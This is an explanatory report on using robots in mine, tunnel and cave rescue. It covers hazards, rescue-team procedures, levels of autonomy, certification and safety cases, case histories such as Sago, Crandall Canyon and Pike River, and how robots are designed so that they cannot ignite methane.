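# Robots in underground search and rescue: what must be assured before autonomous teams are sent in

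## What robots are asked to do in underground rescue

Underground rescue robots enter a mine, tunnel or cave after an accident and send back pictures, gas readings and maps from places that people cannot yet reach safely. The US mine regulator has had one since 2004. Research groups now build teams of walking, rolling and flying robots that make many of their own decisions. But in most real rescues so far, a person has steered the robot the whole way by cable or radio, so these rescues provide little evidence about robots that steer themselves.

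Shoureshi, Kravitz and colleagues (2009), in *Mobile robots in mine rescue and recovery*, counted 525 US mining disasters between 1900 and 2007, defined as accidents with at least five deaths, which killed 12,823 people in total. In November 2026, a methane explosion killed four people at a coal mine in Colombia, according to ABC News' *Rescuers recover last 2 bodies after methane blast kills 4* (2026).

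### Why people cannot simply go in

On 20 July 2026 an explosion, probably of methane, hit a hydropower tunnel under construction in Sikkim, in north-eastern India. *Toxic Gases Keep Rescue Teams From Saving 13 Workers Trapped* (Schneid, 2026) reported that rescuers found carbon monoxide and very poor visibility, and could work only in shifts of about 15 minutes. The accident site was 1.5 kilometres inside the tunnel. Six officials who entered to help also became trapped. Two days after the blast, *Toxic gas slows efforts to rescue 13 workers trapped* (Hussain, 2026) reported that gas and rising water were still delaying teams with breathing equipment, and *Sikkim* (The Pioneer, 2026) reported that the search was suspended while mud and water filled the tunnel. *NHPC Concludes Sikkim Tunnel Rescue After Recovering All 25 Bodies* (ANI, 2026) reported that by 24 July rescuers had brought out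 25 bodies, which accounted for everyone on the operator's list of the trapped.

Most of the hazards in that tunnel are standard, and the US Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) gives figures for them in its guide for rescue teams, *Unified Mine Rescue Training (Advanced)* (2021). Methane explodes when it makes up 5 to 15 per cent of the air and oxygen makes up at least 12.1 per cent. Coal dust in the same air can lower methane's 5 per cent minimum to between 1.5 and 2 per cent. Carbon monoxide, which fires and explosions leave behind, can kill in three hours at 500 parts per million (0.05 per cent). Oxygen is normally about 21 per cent of air, but it can fall low enough for people to pass out (around 9 per cent) or die (6 per cent or less).

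Breathing apparatus protects rescuers from bad air but not from a second explosion, which MSHA treats as always possible. The first blast wrecks the partitions and doors that steer fresh air through a mine, so gas builds up again. A smouldering fire or a damaged live cable can then ignite the gas, and coal dust that the first blast threw into the air can spread the explosion.

Later explosions have trapped or killed rescuers more than once. In Russia in 2010, a second explosion came four and a half hours after the first and trapped 19 rescuers along with 64 miners, according to an early report, World Coal's *Russian coal mine hit by two explosions*. Regan (2016), in *Russian coal mine explosion kills 36, including 5 rescuers*, described another Russian mine where a third blast, three days after the first two, killed five rescuers and a mine employee. Holding rescuers back can also endanger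 the people trapped. At New Zealand's Pike River mine in 2010, explosive gas and signs of fire kept rescuers out for five days, until a second explosion ended most hope for the 29 men inside. Some families believed an immediate attempt might have saved the men, according to EHS Today's *Loss of Lives in New Zealand Mine "a National Tragedy"*.

Rock and water also endanger rescuers. At Crandall Canyon, a Utah coal mine, a violent outburst of coal killed six miners in August 2007. Ten days later, during the rescue, a second outburst killed two more miners and a federal inspector, according to MSHA's *Mine Disaster Investigations Since 2000*. After the explosion at the Westray mine in Nova Scotia, rock falls were "almost continuous" while rescuers worked, according to the inquiry report held by the Nova Scotia Archives. Water blocks passages and stores gases such as hydrogen sulphide, which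 escape in large amounts when someone wades through it or starts a pump.

### How a mine rescue team advances

A mine rescue team is a trained group that explores a mine after an accident, using breathing apparatus. The team works forward from a fresh air base, which is set up as close to the damage as possible and has safe air, a clear route to the surface and a communication link to the command centre. If the base is underground, an air lock separates it from the unexplored side. Once a fire has forced the evacuation of a US metal or nonmetal mine, a federal rule allows only people who wear rescue apparatus and have trained in its use to take part in operations beyond the base (reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, 2025).

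The captain leads the team beyond the base and inspects the roof and walls. In smoke, the members clip themselves together and trail a cable back to the base. They explore every side passage as they come to it, a practice called tying in, because a fire in a parallel passage could spread behind them and cut off their escape. MSHA recommends stopping every 15 to 20 minutes to check people and apparatus. One backup team waits at the base and another on the surface. A trip usually lasts two hours at most, and a common recommendation is to advance no more than 1,000 feet (about 300 metres).

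To go deeper, the team has to move the base. It must build a new air lock further in, repair the ventilation between the old base and the new one, flush out the bad air, and test every dead end and high spot before anyone else moves up. Each move covers 1,000 feet, so a survivor one mile in is five moves away, and a coal mine often has several parallel passages to clear at each stage. Members can search faster by spreading out through neighbouring passages and reporting by radio, but they may do this only where the air is clear of smoke.

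Slow rescues sometimes succeed. The Straits Times' *Major tunnel and underground rescue operations* (2026) lists nine miners saved after 77 hours in Pennsylvania in 2002, 41 tunnel workers after 17 days in India in 2023, and two people pulled from a Nepalese tunnel in September 2026, nine days after a flood of ice and mud. The list is mostly successes, so it can't be used to estimate the odds. But it shows why managers badly want to know early whether anyone is alive and where, because the answer affects how much risk to rescuers they can justify.

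### Mines, tunnels and caves

Engineers designed most of the machines described below for coal mines. Explosive gas is an expected hazard there, and it determines what equipment may enter. A mine's map helps the robot by showing the layout before the accident, and parallel passages may offer a way round a blockage.

A tunnel under construction often has only one way in. Its shape is simple and its builders know it, but debris, mud, standing water and abandoned machinery lie along that route, and a robot that breaks down there may become another obstacle. A collapse can also close the route, as in India in 2023, when rescuers had to drill through rock, concrete and earth. Gas is harder to predict than in a coal seam. In Sikkim, the operator suspected that a pocket of methane had been sealed in the rock.

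Caves have no ventilation system and no regular layout, and many have no reliable map. A robot may encounter a vertical drop, a squeeze narrower than its body, or a passage full of water. When monsoon rain trapped twelve boys and their football coach in Thailand's Tham Luang cave in 2018, divers found them. A machine built to drive, walk or fly would have been of little use in the flooded sections. A robot's success in a dry coal mine is therefore weak evidence that it would work in a cave like Tham Luang.

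### The jobs and the machines

The first job rescuers want robots to do is scout ahead of the team, inspecting the roof, floor and smoke and measuring gas. According to The Safety Mag, the mine research office of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) wanted robots that could explore several thousand feet ahead through debris, in passages as low as three feet. It also wanted robots that could go down boreholes two to eight inches wide to reach areas miles from any safe access.

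NIOSH later funded three prototypes. *Robotics Technology in Mine Disaster Reconnaissance, Rescue and Recovery* (Trevits, Patts and Luxbacher, 2018) describes them alongside V2, the robot MSHA already owned. A person controls all four remotely.

| Machine | Job | Build | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 | Scouting, gas readings | Tracked, 50 inches tall, over 1,200 pounds | Up to 3,500 feet on fibre-optic cable |
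| Gemini-Scout | Scouting through rubble and up to 18 inches of water | Small tracked vehicle | Over 2,600 feet on cable; over 500 feet by radio in a working coal mine |
| Snake Robot | Looking around the foot of a borehole | Two tracked sections in line, 4 inches across, 27 pounds | Up to 100 feet from the borehole |
| Mule | Carrying supplies and injured people, clearing debris | Diesel, tracked, with bucket and grappling arm | Nearly 600 feet by radio in the open air |

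None of these machines could do all the work. V2 is 14 inches too tall for a three-foot passage. The Snake Robot fits down a narrow hole but can inspect only the area immediately around where it lands. Borehole robots also need waterproofing against pools on the mine floor, a problem engineers faced at Crandall Canyon, according to Scientific American's *Robot-Assisted Rescuers Seek Answers in Wake of Utah Mine Collapse*.

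Legged and flying robots came later to this field. Kurt Kleiner compared the types in Discover in 2023. Wheeled and tracked robots carry heavy loads and large batteries, so they last longest. Legged robots can climb stairs and cross loose rubble, although one fell over on the rubble of a collapsed New York car park. Flying robots map large spaces quickly but soon run out of power, so some teams have a ground robot carry the drone in and release it where the space opens up.

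Mapping and finding people are harder to hand over to robots than taking gas readings. Robots map by SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), building a map from sensor data while estimating their own position in it. Human searchers interpret much of what they find. MSHA tells teams to note which way a blast has blown a partition, and to open any dinner bucket, because trapped miners learn to leave notes there about where they have gone. A robot's camera may well show the bucket, but somebody still has to recognise it as a clue and open it.

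### Who decides where the robot goes

Under remote control, a person drives the robot continuously by cable or radio. Under supervised autonomy, the robot navigates by itself, while a person sets its goals and can step in when contact allows. Under full autonomy, the robot carries out the whole mission with no human input after launch.

The main argument for autonomy is that robots underground can easily lose contact with their operators, because rock blocks radio signals. Gemini-Scout's signal carried over 1,100 feet along a mostly flat, straight passage in NIOSH's mine, but testers in a working mine with an uneven floor reported little more than 500 feet. Cable reaches further, but it can snag on debris or the robot can run over it. From 2017 the US defence research agency DARPA funded a contest in which teams of robots searched underground courses. Viktor Orekhov, an adviser to the agency,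 told Discover that the best teams gave their robots some independence. A robot that lost contact would explore alone for a certain time, then return to radio range and transmit what it had found.

Kostas Alexis, whose team won, described this as working "completely autonomously", with one person giving occasional high-level commands. By the definitions above, it is supervised autonomy, since a person still set goals. The setting was also a competition course with no casualties or explosive gas. Under MSHA guidance, a human team exploring by radio must stop if it loses contact and wait until the link returns. A robot that continues alone does what the guidance forbids rescuers to do. The justification has to be that losing a robot matters less than losing a person, which holds only if losing the robot harms nobody else.

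### Standards, certificates and safety cases

A standard is a published set of requirements. A certificate is a formal statement by an authorised body that a particular product meets a particular standard. For example, Part 18 of the US mine safety regulations serves as a legally binding standard for electrical equipment in mines where the air may be explosive. In February 2004 MSHA's approval centre certified that V2 met it, which made the robot "permissible", the US legal term for equipment approved for such mines. In 2018 Trevits and colleagues wrote that V2 was still the only robot in the United States with that approval.

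The approval concerns ignition, so a permissible robot can still jam in the only passage or drive past an injured miner without detecting him. Covering those failures requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. The evidence would include V2's certificate, and might also include results from trials in smoke, a plan for a broken cable, and reasons to think that the mine resembles the one where the trials took place. The review *Robots in Mine Search and Rescue Operations* found no comprehensive guidelines for designing and deploying robots in harsh underground environments, so developers have to rely on their own judgement.

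The "stated setting" is called the operational design domain, a term borrowed from automated driving for the conditions under which a system is designed to work safely. For a mine robot, these might include a maximum water depth, slope, smoke density and methane concentration. The concept is hard to apply underground because rescuers send in a robot when they do not know the conditions, whereas an operator of driverless cars can check the weather before a trip. The robot therefore has to detect for itself that it has left its domain and respond appropriately. Gemini-Scout's engineers changed its software so that it powers down in high concentrations of methane, which lowers the risk of a spark but leaves a disabled robot in the passage.

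Before sending in a robot, rescuers need to consider whether it could make things worse. MSHA warns teams that battery-powered equipment left running underground after an explosion can ignite gas, and a battery-powered rescue robot could do the same. It might also stir up dust or gas-laden water, or block the way for the people behind it. Breakdowns are common enough to take seriously. An hour into the DARPA contest, most teams had only one or two robots still working.

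Rescuers also need to know whether they can rely on what a robot reports. A methane detector gives false readings where there is too little oxygen. Methane also collects under the roof, where MSHA has teams test within 12 inches of the rock, but a low robot may carry its sensor close to the floor. A false all-clear could send a team into explosive air, and a false report that a section is empty could end the search for someone still alive there.

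## What happened when robots were sent into mines and tunnels

Ground rescue robots have been used most often in mine accidents. *Soma Turkey Mine Disasters* (2014), from the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR), counts 28 disasters between 2001 and 2013 where rescuers used robots or had them on site. Twelve of these were in underground mines. At three of the mines, a robot was on site but rescuers could not use it. The count comes from Robin Murphy, a roboticist who has taken robots to disasters with CRASAR since 2001.

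In 2010 reporters asked two specialists whether robots had ever been effective after a mine accident. Sean Dessureault, a mining engineer at the University of Arizona, replied "Used in the past, yes. Used effectively, no," according to Science Media Centre's *Experts on effectiveness of robots in mine rescue operations*. Murphy agreed that there had been no "live saves", but said robots had shown rescuers what conditions were like and searched places people could not enter. By her standard, a robot can be effective even when nobody underground has survived. None of the later underground cases described below produced a live save either.

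### Excel No. 3 and Sago

The clearest success in a mine was an early one, at the Excel No. 3 mine, where a fire started at a conveyor belt on 26 December 2004. MSHA sent in its robot under remote control. According to Schmidt (2005), in *Cutting-edge MSHA robot*, it recorded video and took gas and temperature readings, so rescue teams knew what they would meet before they went in. The operator struggled to get it past some obstructions but completed the survey. Schmidt's information came from Jeff Kravitz, who was responsible for MSHA's mine emergency operations and so was not a neutral source. The article gives no distance or gas figures, and it describes the recovery of a mine after a fire, with no mention of missing miners. It supports the use of robots for scouting but provides little evidence about finding people.

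A year later, MSHA had to search for miners after an explosion at the Sago mine in West Virginia on 2 January 2006. The explosion killed 12 miners and severely injured another. Rescuers took two days to reach them, about three kilometres from the surface. Air full of carbon monoxide and methane was the main obstacle and debris a lesser one, according to Murphy, Tadokoro and colleagues in *Search and Rescue Robotics*. MSHA had bought its tracked robot, V2, for this kind of accident.

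The robot V2 was in Tennessee for repairs that day. MSHA halted the repairs and had it brought to the mine, where an operator drove it by fibre-optic cable. It travelled about 700 metres into the mine before getting stuck on rails. MSHA's *Sago Mine Rescue Effort* mentions neither the rails nor the distance, but reports that V2 had trouble collecting information about the air. Rescuers "quickly set aside" the robot, and MSHA wrote that it had not delayed the teams.

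Problems with gas readings may have mattered more than the rails. Air leaving the mine contained 500 parts per million of carbon monoxide and 1.5 per cent methane, and MSHA held the teams back until the trend in those readings indicated that no fire was burning. MSHA could not have determined from a robot's pictures alone whether it was safe to enter, but a robot that could measure the air deep inside might have shortened the wait.

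V2 could not have driven from the surface to the miners, even on a clear floor. MSHA's *Mine Rescue Robot* gives its range as 5,000 feet (about 1,500 metres), and the miners were about twice that far away. Trevits and colleagues later gave a lower figure for the range.

Murphy and colleagues drew several lessons from Sago. V2 began as a bomb-disposal robot, and they considered putting such a machine in an explosion-proof enclosure a stopgap. The cable survived at Sago, but damage in earlier tests and mine reopenings had shown it to be a weak point. Steering by camera also distracted the operator from the search.

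Later in 2006, Congress passed a mine safety law that funded the research behind the smaller US prototypes, Gemini-Scout and the Snake Robot. Progress was slow. Trevits and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a 30-day field test of Gemini-Scout had shown that its batteries were heavy and its track motors unreliable. The Snake Robot's fibre-optic cable failed where it joined the body. Meanwhile, MSHA kept using V2 in emergencies, "with varying levels of success".

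### A borehole robot at Crandall Canyon

At Sago the robot drove in through the mine's entrance. In August 2007, six miners were missing 1,500 feet (about 460 metres) below the surface at Crandall Canyon in Utah, and rescuers looked for them through boreholes drilled from the mountain above. The holes were 2.5 to nearly 9 inches wide, and each took at least 40 hours to drill.

No robot at the site would fit. PipeEye, a pipe-inspection company, had the control electronics and more than a mile of cable, but its robots were too large, so its technicians moved the electronics from one of them into a crawler built on narrow tracks from another manufacturer, Inuktun. Scientific American called the result "hastily improvised". Murphy, whose centre was helping at MSHA's request, later described the Inuktun crawler as the only robot designed specifically for mine rescue. Both descriptions can be true,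 because the crew designed it for this mine during the emergency.

The ground was still moving, and the sixth and seventh boreholes collapsed before the robot could use them. It reached the mine floor through the fourth and travelled about seven feet. Its cameras showed wire mesh hanging from the roof and what PipeEye's senior technician, James Milward, called "piles of rocks and mud". The crew left the robot down the hole overnight. By morning the hole had shifted, and the robot jammed 52 feet below the surface on its way out. The crew tried to free it with a 400-pound chisel, but had to abandon the $35,000 machine.

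Rescuers learned that conditions at the bottom of the borehole were worse than they had expected, but they learned nothing about the missing miners. A camera lowered on a cable might have shown nearly as much, because the robot travelled only seven feet. Milward said he would use a smaller robot next time. Murphy wanted robots with watertight bodies and cameras mounted higher, clear of the debris. Murphy also thought it unreasonable to expect tired people at a rescue site to make up for a robot's shortcomings.

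The crew could use an improvised robot only because tests had found no significant methane in the mine, according to CRASAR's *China and West Virginia* (2010). It adds that the same freedom applied that year at Midas, a gold mine where Murphy's group helped with another small robot. CRASAR does not say what that robot achieved.

### Five robots at Pike River

After an explosion at New Zealand's Pike River coal mine on 19 November 2010, 29 men were missing and gas readings were off the scale. Four days later, the New Zealand army sent a bomb-disposal robot on a control cable into the mine's 2.2-kilometre entrance tunnel. Rescuers expected much of the tunnel to be clear.

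The army robot sent into the Pike River mine stopped after about 550 metres because it got wet. Water was foreseeable because the mine cut its coal with water jets, but according to Price's *Army robot short-circuits*, the risk assessments had apparently not covered whether the robot was waterproof. David Cliff, a mine safety specialist at the University of Queensland, had already objected that robots seldom coped with the damage in mines, that their cables broke easily, and that they were not built for flammable air. Nothing suggests that the Pike River robots ignited anything, but rescuers took that risk by sending them in.

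Operators restarted the robot overnight, and it reached about 1,000 metres before its battery ran out. A second army robot got to about 800 metres. Price reported the next day, in *Pike search efforts still based on robots*, that the only notable find was a miner's cap lamp, still lit. The lamp belonged to one of the two men who had walked out after the explosion, so it did not indicate where the others were.

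That same morning a new borehole reached the mine workings. The air from it was very high in carbon monoxide and methane and fairly low in oxygen. Managers learned more about the men's chances from this air than from the robots, although it came from only one spot. The second explosion came later that day.

Meanwhile, a larger machine had arrived from Water Corporation, a utility in Western Australia. This remotely operated tunnel inspection vehicle had eight cameras, a gas detector and a microphone, and was built to travel up to four kilometres in wet tunnels. The mine's chief executive doubted that it would fit past a loading machine about 1,400 metres into the mine.

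Crews found the robots when they re-entered the tunnel in 2020. Scoop's *Further Robots Recovered* lists a Water Corporation robot at 532 metres, army robots at 759 and 944 metres, and a second Water Corporation robot at 953 metres. The robot at 953 metres weighed 1,200 kilograms and had gone in after the explosions, carrying a smaller robot that travelled on alone. The smaller robot was farther up the tunnel and had not yet been recovered. The army robots' positions roughly match the 800 and 1,000 metres reported in 2010, so the early figures were probably estimates that were slightly too high.

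None of the four larger robots came within 400 metres of the loading machine, and the mine workings were further on. Scoop does not report why the Water Corporation machines stopped. One vehicle with a stated range of four kilometres travelled less than one, which is a good reason to treat a manufacturer's stated range as an upper limit.

### Tunnels full of mud

On 22 February 2025, the roof of the Srisailam Left Bank Canal (SLBC) tunnel in the Indian state of Telangana collapsed and trapped eight workers. About 18 days later, officials sent in a robot to remove sludge so that people could dig further. Workers also installed a vacuum tanker.

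Nine days after it arrived, the robot was still not fully operational. Telangana Today's *SLBC rescue operations* (2025) blamed "network and technical issues" without giving details, and called the robot "automated" without explaining who or what controlled it. A network fault could have cut off its operators, or only its video and sensor data. The operation ended on 26 April, after rescuers had recovered two bodies, according to *Tunnel Collapsed at Distt- Nagarkurnool, Telangana*, an account by India's National Disaster Response Force (NDRF). Too little has been published about the machine for future rescuers to learn which fault to fix, but the SLBC operation does show that if a robot depends on a network, someone has to build one in the tunnel first.

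Mud caused a drone search to fail in Nepal in 2026. On 26 August a glacier collapse sent a flood of rock, ice and water down valleys in Tibet and Nepal. At least 900 workers were missing from 12 hydropower projects, and officials believed about 500 of them were inside tunnels. Manish Maharjan, a filmmaker and drone pilot, joined the army's rescue effort the next day with drones carrying thermal cameras, which show warm objects such as bodies.

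In AsiaOne's *'No hollow or empty space'* (2026), Maharjan described finding tunnels "filled with mud like toothpaste in a tube". At the Rasuwagadhi project, he flew a drone to the end of the tunnel and found no sign of life. He said he could fly only in long, straight tunnels because bends made the drones much harder to control. Thermal cameras also cannot see through mud, so a search like this can miss a person behind a blockage or in a side chamber.

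The same drones did much better outside. Maharjan said they helped find people stranded on hillsides and in isolated places, including caves. The pilots called out through loudspeakers, and sometimes played songs, then waited for an answer. This was the closest any of these cases came to a live rescue. The simple method worked only if survivors could hear and respond and the drone could get close to them.

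### Liushenyu and the gaps in the record

On 22 May 2026 a gas explosion at the Liushenyu coal mine in Shanxi, northern China, killed 82 people and left two missing. Rescuers sent a robot underground early on 24 May, more than a day after the blast. It had gas sensors and a live camera, according to CGTN's *Rescue robot joins search after Shanxi coal mine gas explosion* (2026). Another CGTN report (2026) mentioned several "reconnaissance robots". Rescue workers operated them, according to African Eye Report's *At Least 82 Killed in Chinese Coal Mine Explosion*. That suggests remote control, but "operated" could also mean that a person set goals for a robot that steered itself.

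A 67-member national rescue team had already spent more than eight hours underground before it deployed robots (Zhu, 2026, *Rescuers work around the clock to find the missing*). The robots were meant to extend the search into areas that people could not reach. Officials believed the two missing miners were in passages blocked by rubble or water. Rescuers had three tunnels to search, each about a kilometre long, and the mine's plans did not match its real layout (Zhu, Yang and Cui, 2026, *Rescue efforts continue at Shanxi mine blast site*).

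The false plans matter for any robot that relies on a map made before the accident. If a human team finds a wall where the plan shows a passage, it can question the plan. A robot would need to do the same, and to work out whether the passage is newly blocked or the plan was always wrong.

CGTN's *Robot joins rescue efforts after northern China mine accident* (2026) described the robot as able to cross flooded tunnels, but reported no result. Two weeks later, two miners were still missing, according to Global Times' *Three local emergency management officials placed under investigation* (2026). The news reports don't show whether the robot measured dangerous gas and kept a team out of it, or stopped at the first pool of water.

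Most accidents are documented even less. When a gas outburst killed seven miners at the Yangmeishan mine in Hunan in August 2026, Sxcoal's *Rescue ends at Hunan coal mine gas outburst, 7 dead* credited professional rescue teams that worked around the clock. Brief reports like this seldom list equipment, so rescuers may have used robots that nobody wrote about. These gaps could make robots look better or worse than they are, because rescuers have little reason to publicise a robot that broke down, and a routine gas survey that went well is not news.

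The evidence is weakest for caves. In Laos in 2026, international dive teams searched a flooded cave for two missing gold miners after five others had come out alive. A diver quoted by Paramasivam (2026) in *Search Operations End In Flood-hit Laos Cave, Two Miners Remain Missing* described falling boulders, low oxygen and a narrow passage. The Lao government stopped the search because of the danger to the divers. A robot that could swim through that passage would have been valuable, but there is no well-documented case of a robot searching a cave for missing people. The drones Maharjan described come closest, but he did not say whether they flew inside the caves or only called from the entrance.

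### Results on easier ground

Robots have a somewhat better record in collapsed buildings, where Murphy's group has also used them. After the 2001 World Trade Center attacks, rescuers used small tracked robots to look into gaps that were still on fire or too narrow for a person or dog. The robots went 5 to 20 metres into the rubble, while a camera on a pole reached about two metres (Murphy, 2004, *Trial by Fire*). They found about ten sets of remains and no survivors. Operators lost only one robot. Its radio link failed, it stopped, and the safety rope broke as they pulled it back.

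The ground under a robot can affect the outcome more than its design does. At a mudslide in La Conchita, California, in January 2005, Murphy's group sent the same model of tracked robot into two damaged houses. A root pulled its tracks off within two minutes in the first house, and a thick carpet did the same within four minutes in the second. Later that year, after Hurricane Katrina, a rescue team in Mississippi used the same model on the smooth linoleum of an apartment building's ground floor and confirmed that nobody was trapped there. Murphy and colleagues blamed the La Conchita failures on a track designed for smooth ducts and on a lack of realistic testing that might have revealed the problem.

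A mine after an explosion is more like the mudslide than the apartment building. The Excel No. 3 case suggests that a robot can still be useful if the route is mostly open, but rescuers may not know whether it is until a robot has tried it.

### What stopped the robots

The table sets out what is known about each underground case.

| Case | Control | Furthest point | What stopped or limited it | Result |
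|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excel No. 3, after the 2004 fire | Remote control | Not known | Tight spots | Video and gas readings before teams entered |
| Sago, 2006 | Remote control by cable | About 700 m | Rails; trouble with gas readings | Set aside |
| Crandall Canyon, 2007 | Remote control by cable | About 2 m from the borehole | Debris and mud; shifting borehole on the way out | Showed conditions at one spot; robot lost |
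| Pike River, army robots, 2010 | Remote control by cable | 944 m and 759 m | Water, then a flat battery; cause unknown for the second | Cap lamp found; robots left until 2020 |
| Pike River, Water Corporation robots | Remote control | 532 m and 953 m; smaller robot further in | Not known | Robots left until 2020 |
| SLBC, 2025 | Not known; called "automated" | Not known | Network and technical trouble | Not fully working after nine days |
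| Liushenyu, 2026 | Operated by rescue workers | Not known | Not known | No finding reported; two people still missing |
| Nepal tunnels, 2026 | Piloted drones | End of one tunnel | Mud and bends | No sign of life in the tunnel |

These cases provide hardly any evidence about autonomy. Murphy and colleagues wrote that people had remotely controlled every robot used at a disaster up to 2006. People also drove or piloted the robots at Crandall Canyon, at Pike River and in Nepal. SLBC is the only case in the table where a robot may have worked by itself, and the only sign of this is the word "automated". No case shows a robot choosing its own route through a damaged mine or a team of robots dividing up a search.

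Autonomy might have helped with some of these failures but not others. A drone that could steer itself round bends might have gone further in some of Nepal's tunnels, and a robot that did not need constant contact might have worked better on the poor network at SLBC, if lost contact was the problem. At Sago, good software might have steered V2 clear of the rails, or it might have driven onto them as the operator did. But no navigation software would have kept water out of the army robot at Pike River or held the borehole open at Crandall Canyon. Autonomy would also free the operator to look for people.

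Rescuers have sometimes chosen not to use autonomy. After the US hurricanes of 2005, operators had small aircraft that could fly a preset route by themselves but preferred to direct them live. These aircraft flew in the open air, however, where radio worked. Murphy and colleagues concluded that rescuers would want a robot to act as an extension of themselves, but in the same chapter they listed more autonomous navigation among the needs exposed by the Sago mine disaster.

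*Research and experiment of a new type of coal mine rescue robot* describes a robot from the China University of Mining and Technology that has national safety certification for coal mines. In underground trials, operators controlled it remotely for rescue work, and the engineers added self-steering as an upgrade. Yin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent mining rescue robots and their key technologies*, still listed lighter explosion-proof designs, better movement over rough ground and cooperation between robots as future work.

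### Murphy's case for trying anyway

On the day the first robot failed at Pike River, CRASAR published *Pike River Mine robots fails* (2010), a short post defending the attempt. It argued that a robot can fail in many ways, but "a single success could save 29 lives", and that if this attempt did not succeed, rescuers would learn from it for the next one. The post reflects Murphy's view that people were judging an immature technology by its failures in one of the hardest settings.

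The record is too short to refute the first part of the argument, which is about odds. By 2010, Murphy's group had helped with robots at two mine disasters and studied MSHA's use of them at seven others, and robots had not led to a live rescue at any of the nine. If a robot had a one-in-ten chance of saving someone each time, nine failures in a row would still happen about 39 per cent of the time. The true chance may be lower, and in some accidents nobody was left alive to save.

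Murphy's argument also depends on a failed robot doing little harm compared with the loss of a life. At Sago that was roughly true, since MSHA said the teams lost no time. At Crandall Canyon the robot became stuck in a hole that had taken at least 40 hours to drill. At Pike River the danger was greater, because the robots had no protection against igniting the gas. To take invented figures, if a robot had a one per cent chance of leading rescuers to all 29 men alive, and the same chance of setting off an explosion that killed them, the expected gain would be zero. Rescuers need some estimate of both chances before they can use the argument to justify sending a robot in.

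Learning from failure has been slower than Murphy hoped. Her group recommended waterproof robots after the World Trade Center attacks, and the problem came up again at Crandall Canyon, yet water stopped the first robot at Pike River nine years after the attacks. Part of the reason is that mine rescuers, according to Dessureault, almost always used robots adapted from military work or bomb disposal, so the people who had learned from the last accident might have no say in which robots were sent to the next one. Learning also requires knowing why the last robot stopped, and nobody has published the cause for most of the machines at Pike River, SLBC and Liushenyu.

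## Keeping the robot from igniting gas

The robots at Pike River drove into a mine full of methane with no protection against igniting it. Engineers can build electrical machines that work safely in such air, and several rescue robots are officially approved for it. But the protection makes a robot heavy and restricts the motors, batteries and sensors it can carry. Some designs also have to switch off in the gas that rescuers want them to investigate.

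### How a robot can ignite methane

Methane is explosive when it makes up 5 to 15 per cent of the air. A richer mixture cannot explode, but it becomes explosive when more air mixes in, as Kissell (2006) explains in *Facts About Methane That Are Important To Mine Safety*. A robot that drives from clean air towards a strong source of methane may therefore pass through explosive gas on the way. If it stops in the richer gas, the air around it can become explosive later, when rescuers restore the ventilation.

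Methane ignites most easily at a concentration of about 8 per cent, where a spark of 0.3 millijoules is enough, according to *Minimum Ignition Energy*, a supplier's technical page. The same page lists the static shock a driver can get from a car's ignition key as 5 millijoules, about 17 times as much.

Ordinary electronics store more energy than that. Most circuits contain capacitors, components that hold electric charge and steady the voltage. The energy in a capacitor is

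E = ½CV²

where C is its capacitance in farads and V is the voltage. A capacitor of 100 microfarads at 12 volts holds ½ × 0.0001 × 144 = 0.0072 joules, or 7.2 millijoules. That is 24 times the minimum for ignition. If a loose wire shorts the capacitor, much of this energy can go into a single spark. At 24 volts the same capacitor would hold four times as much. To stay within 0.3 millijoules at 12 volts, it could be no larger than about 4 microfarads. A designer therefore has to keep the stored energy small, slow its release with a resistor, or enclose the circuit so that a spark cannot ignite the mine air.

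Motors are harder to make safe. A motor's windings store energy while current flows, and interrupting the current can release that energy as a spark at the switch, so even turning a robot off can ignite gas. A jammed track can make its motor overheat, and a hot enough surface ignites methane without a spark.

Light can also ignite gas by heating dust. In *Ignition Of Methane-Air Mixtures By Laser Heated Small Particles*, Dubaniewicz, Cashdollar and colleagues directed laser light through optical fibres onto small targets in methane and air. With the thinnest fibre, 0.6 watts on iron oxide was enough to ignite the gas. Data links and mapping lasers normally use far less power, but a robot with a stronger laser would need checking.

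The materials in a robot's body can also ignite gas. *Implementation of Explosion Safety Regulations in Design of a Mobile Robot* (Novák, Kot and colleagues, 2018) describes TeleRescuer, a European prototype for exploring coal mines after an accident. Safety rules prevented its designers from using light alloys such as aluminium and titanium, which can throw off very hot sparks when they strike rusty steel. The rules also limited the area of ungrounded plastic, which builds up static charge. The designers used steel, rubber and glass instead. Such limits are especially awkward for drones and legged robots, which need to be light.

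### Strong boxes and weak circuits

Under US rules, designers can protect electrical equipment either by putting it in an explosion-proof enclosure or by making it intrinsically safe, according to MSHA's *Testing, Evaluation, and Approval of Electric Motor-Driven Mine Equipment and Accessories* (2024).

An explosion-proof enclosure, which European engineers call flameproof, is a strong box that methane can enter. If a spark ignites the gas inside, the walls withstand the pressure. Burning gas can escape only through long, narrow joints, which cool it so that it cannot ignite methane in the air outside.

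TeleRescuer's engineers simulated an explosion inside the robot's body at 3 megapascals, about 30 times atmospheric pressure. In their first design, the stress on the top cover peaked at 1,900 megapascals, twice what the stainless steel could take before breaking. Reshaping the cover reduced the peaks to between 580 and 650 megapascals. The steel starts to bend permanently at 500 megapascals, so the cover should survive an explosion but might not be fit for reuse. The simulated explosion also opened a gap of up to 0.474 millimetres in the joint, close to the standard's limit of 0.5. Nobody had yet tested the design with a real explosion.

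The finished robot weighs 590 kilograms. Deuel, Salton and colleagues (2018), who developed Gemini-Scout at Sandia National Laboratories, also report in *Mine Rescue Robotics* that its explosion-proof housings added weight. They recommend reducing the empty space inside the robot.

A robot with many motors needs either many housings or a way for the motors to share them. *A Search-and-Rescue Robot System for Remotely Sensing the Underground Coal Mine Environment* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2017) describes MSRBOTS, a Chinese system of two tracked robots. Each robot has an arm that clears its way by cutting cables and steel bars. Putting a separate motor in a steel shell at each of the arm's three joints would have made the arm too heavy. The engineers instead put two motors in the robot's body, one to supply power and one to switch it between joints, so the arm can move only one joint at a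 time.

Explosion-proof enclosures are built to contain methane explosions and may not contain a battery fire. A damaged or overheated lithium-ion battery can go into thermal runaway, in which chemical reactions inside it produce heat faster than it can escape. *Explosion-Proof Enclosure Failure to Contain a Lithium-Ion Battery Thermal Runaway* (Dubaniewicz, 2025) reports a NIOSH test in which this happened inside a modified version of an MSHA-approved enclosure. Flames shot out of the cover joint in several places, and the cover joint and bottom plate bent beyond the permitted limits. A single test cannot establish how often such enclosures would fail, but designers cannot assume that an approved one will contain a battery fire.

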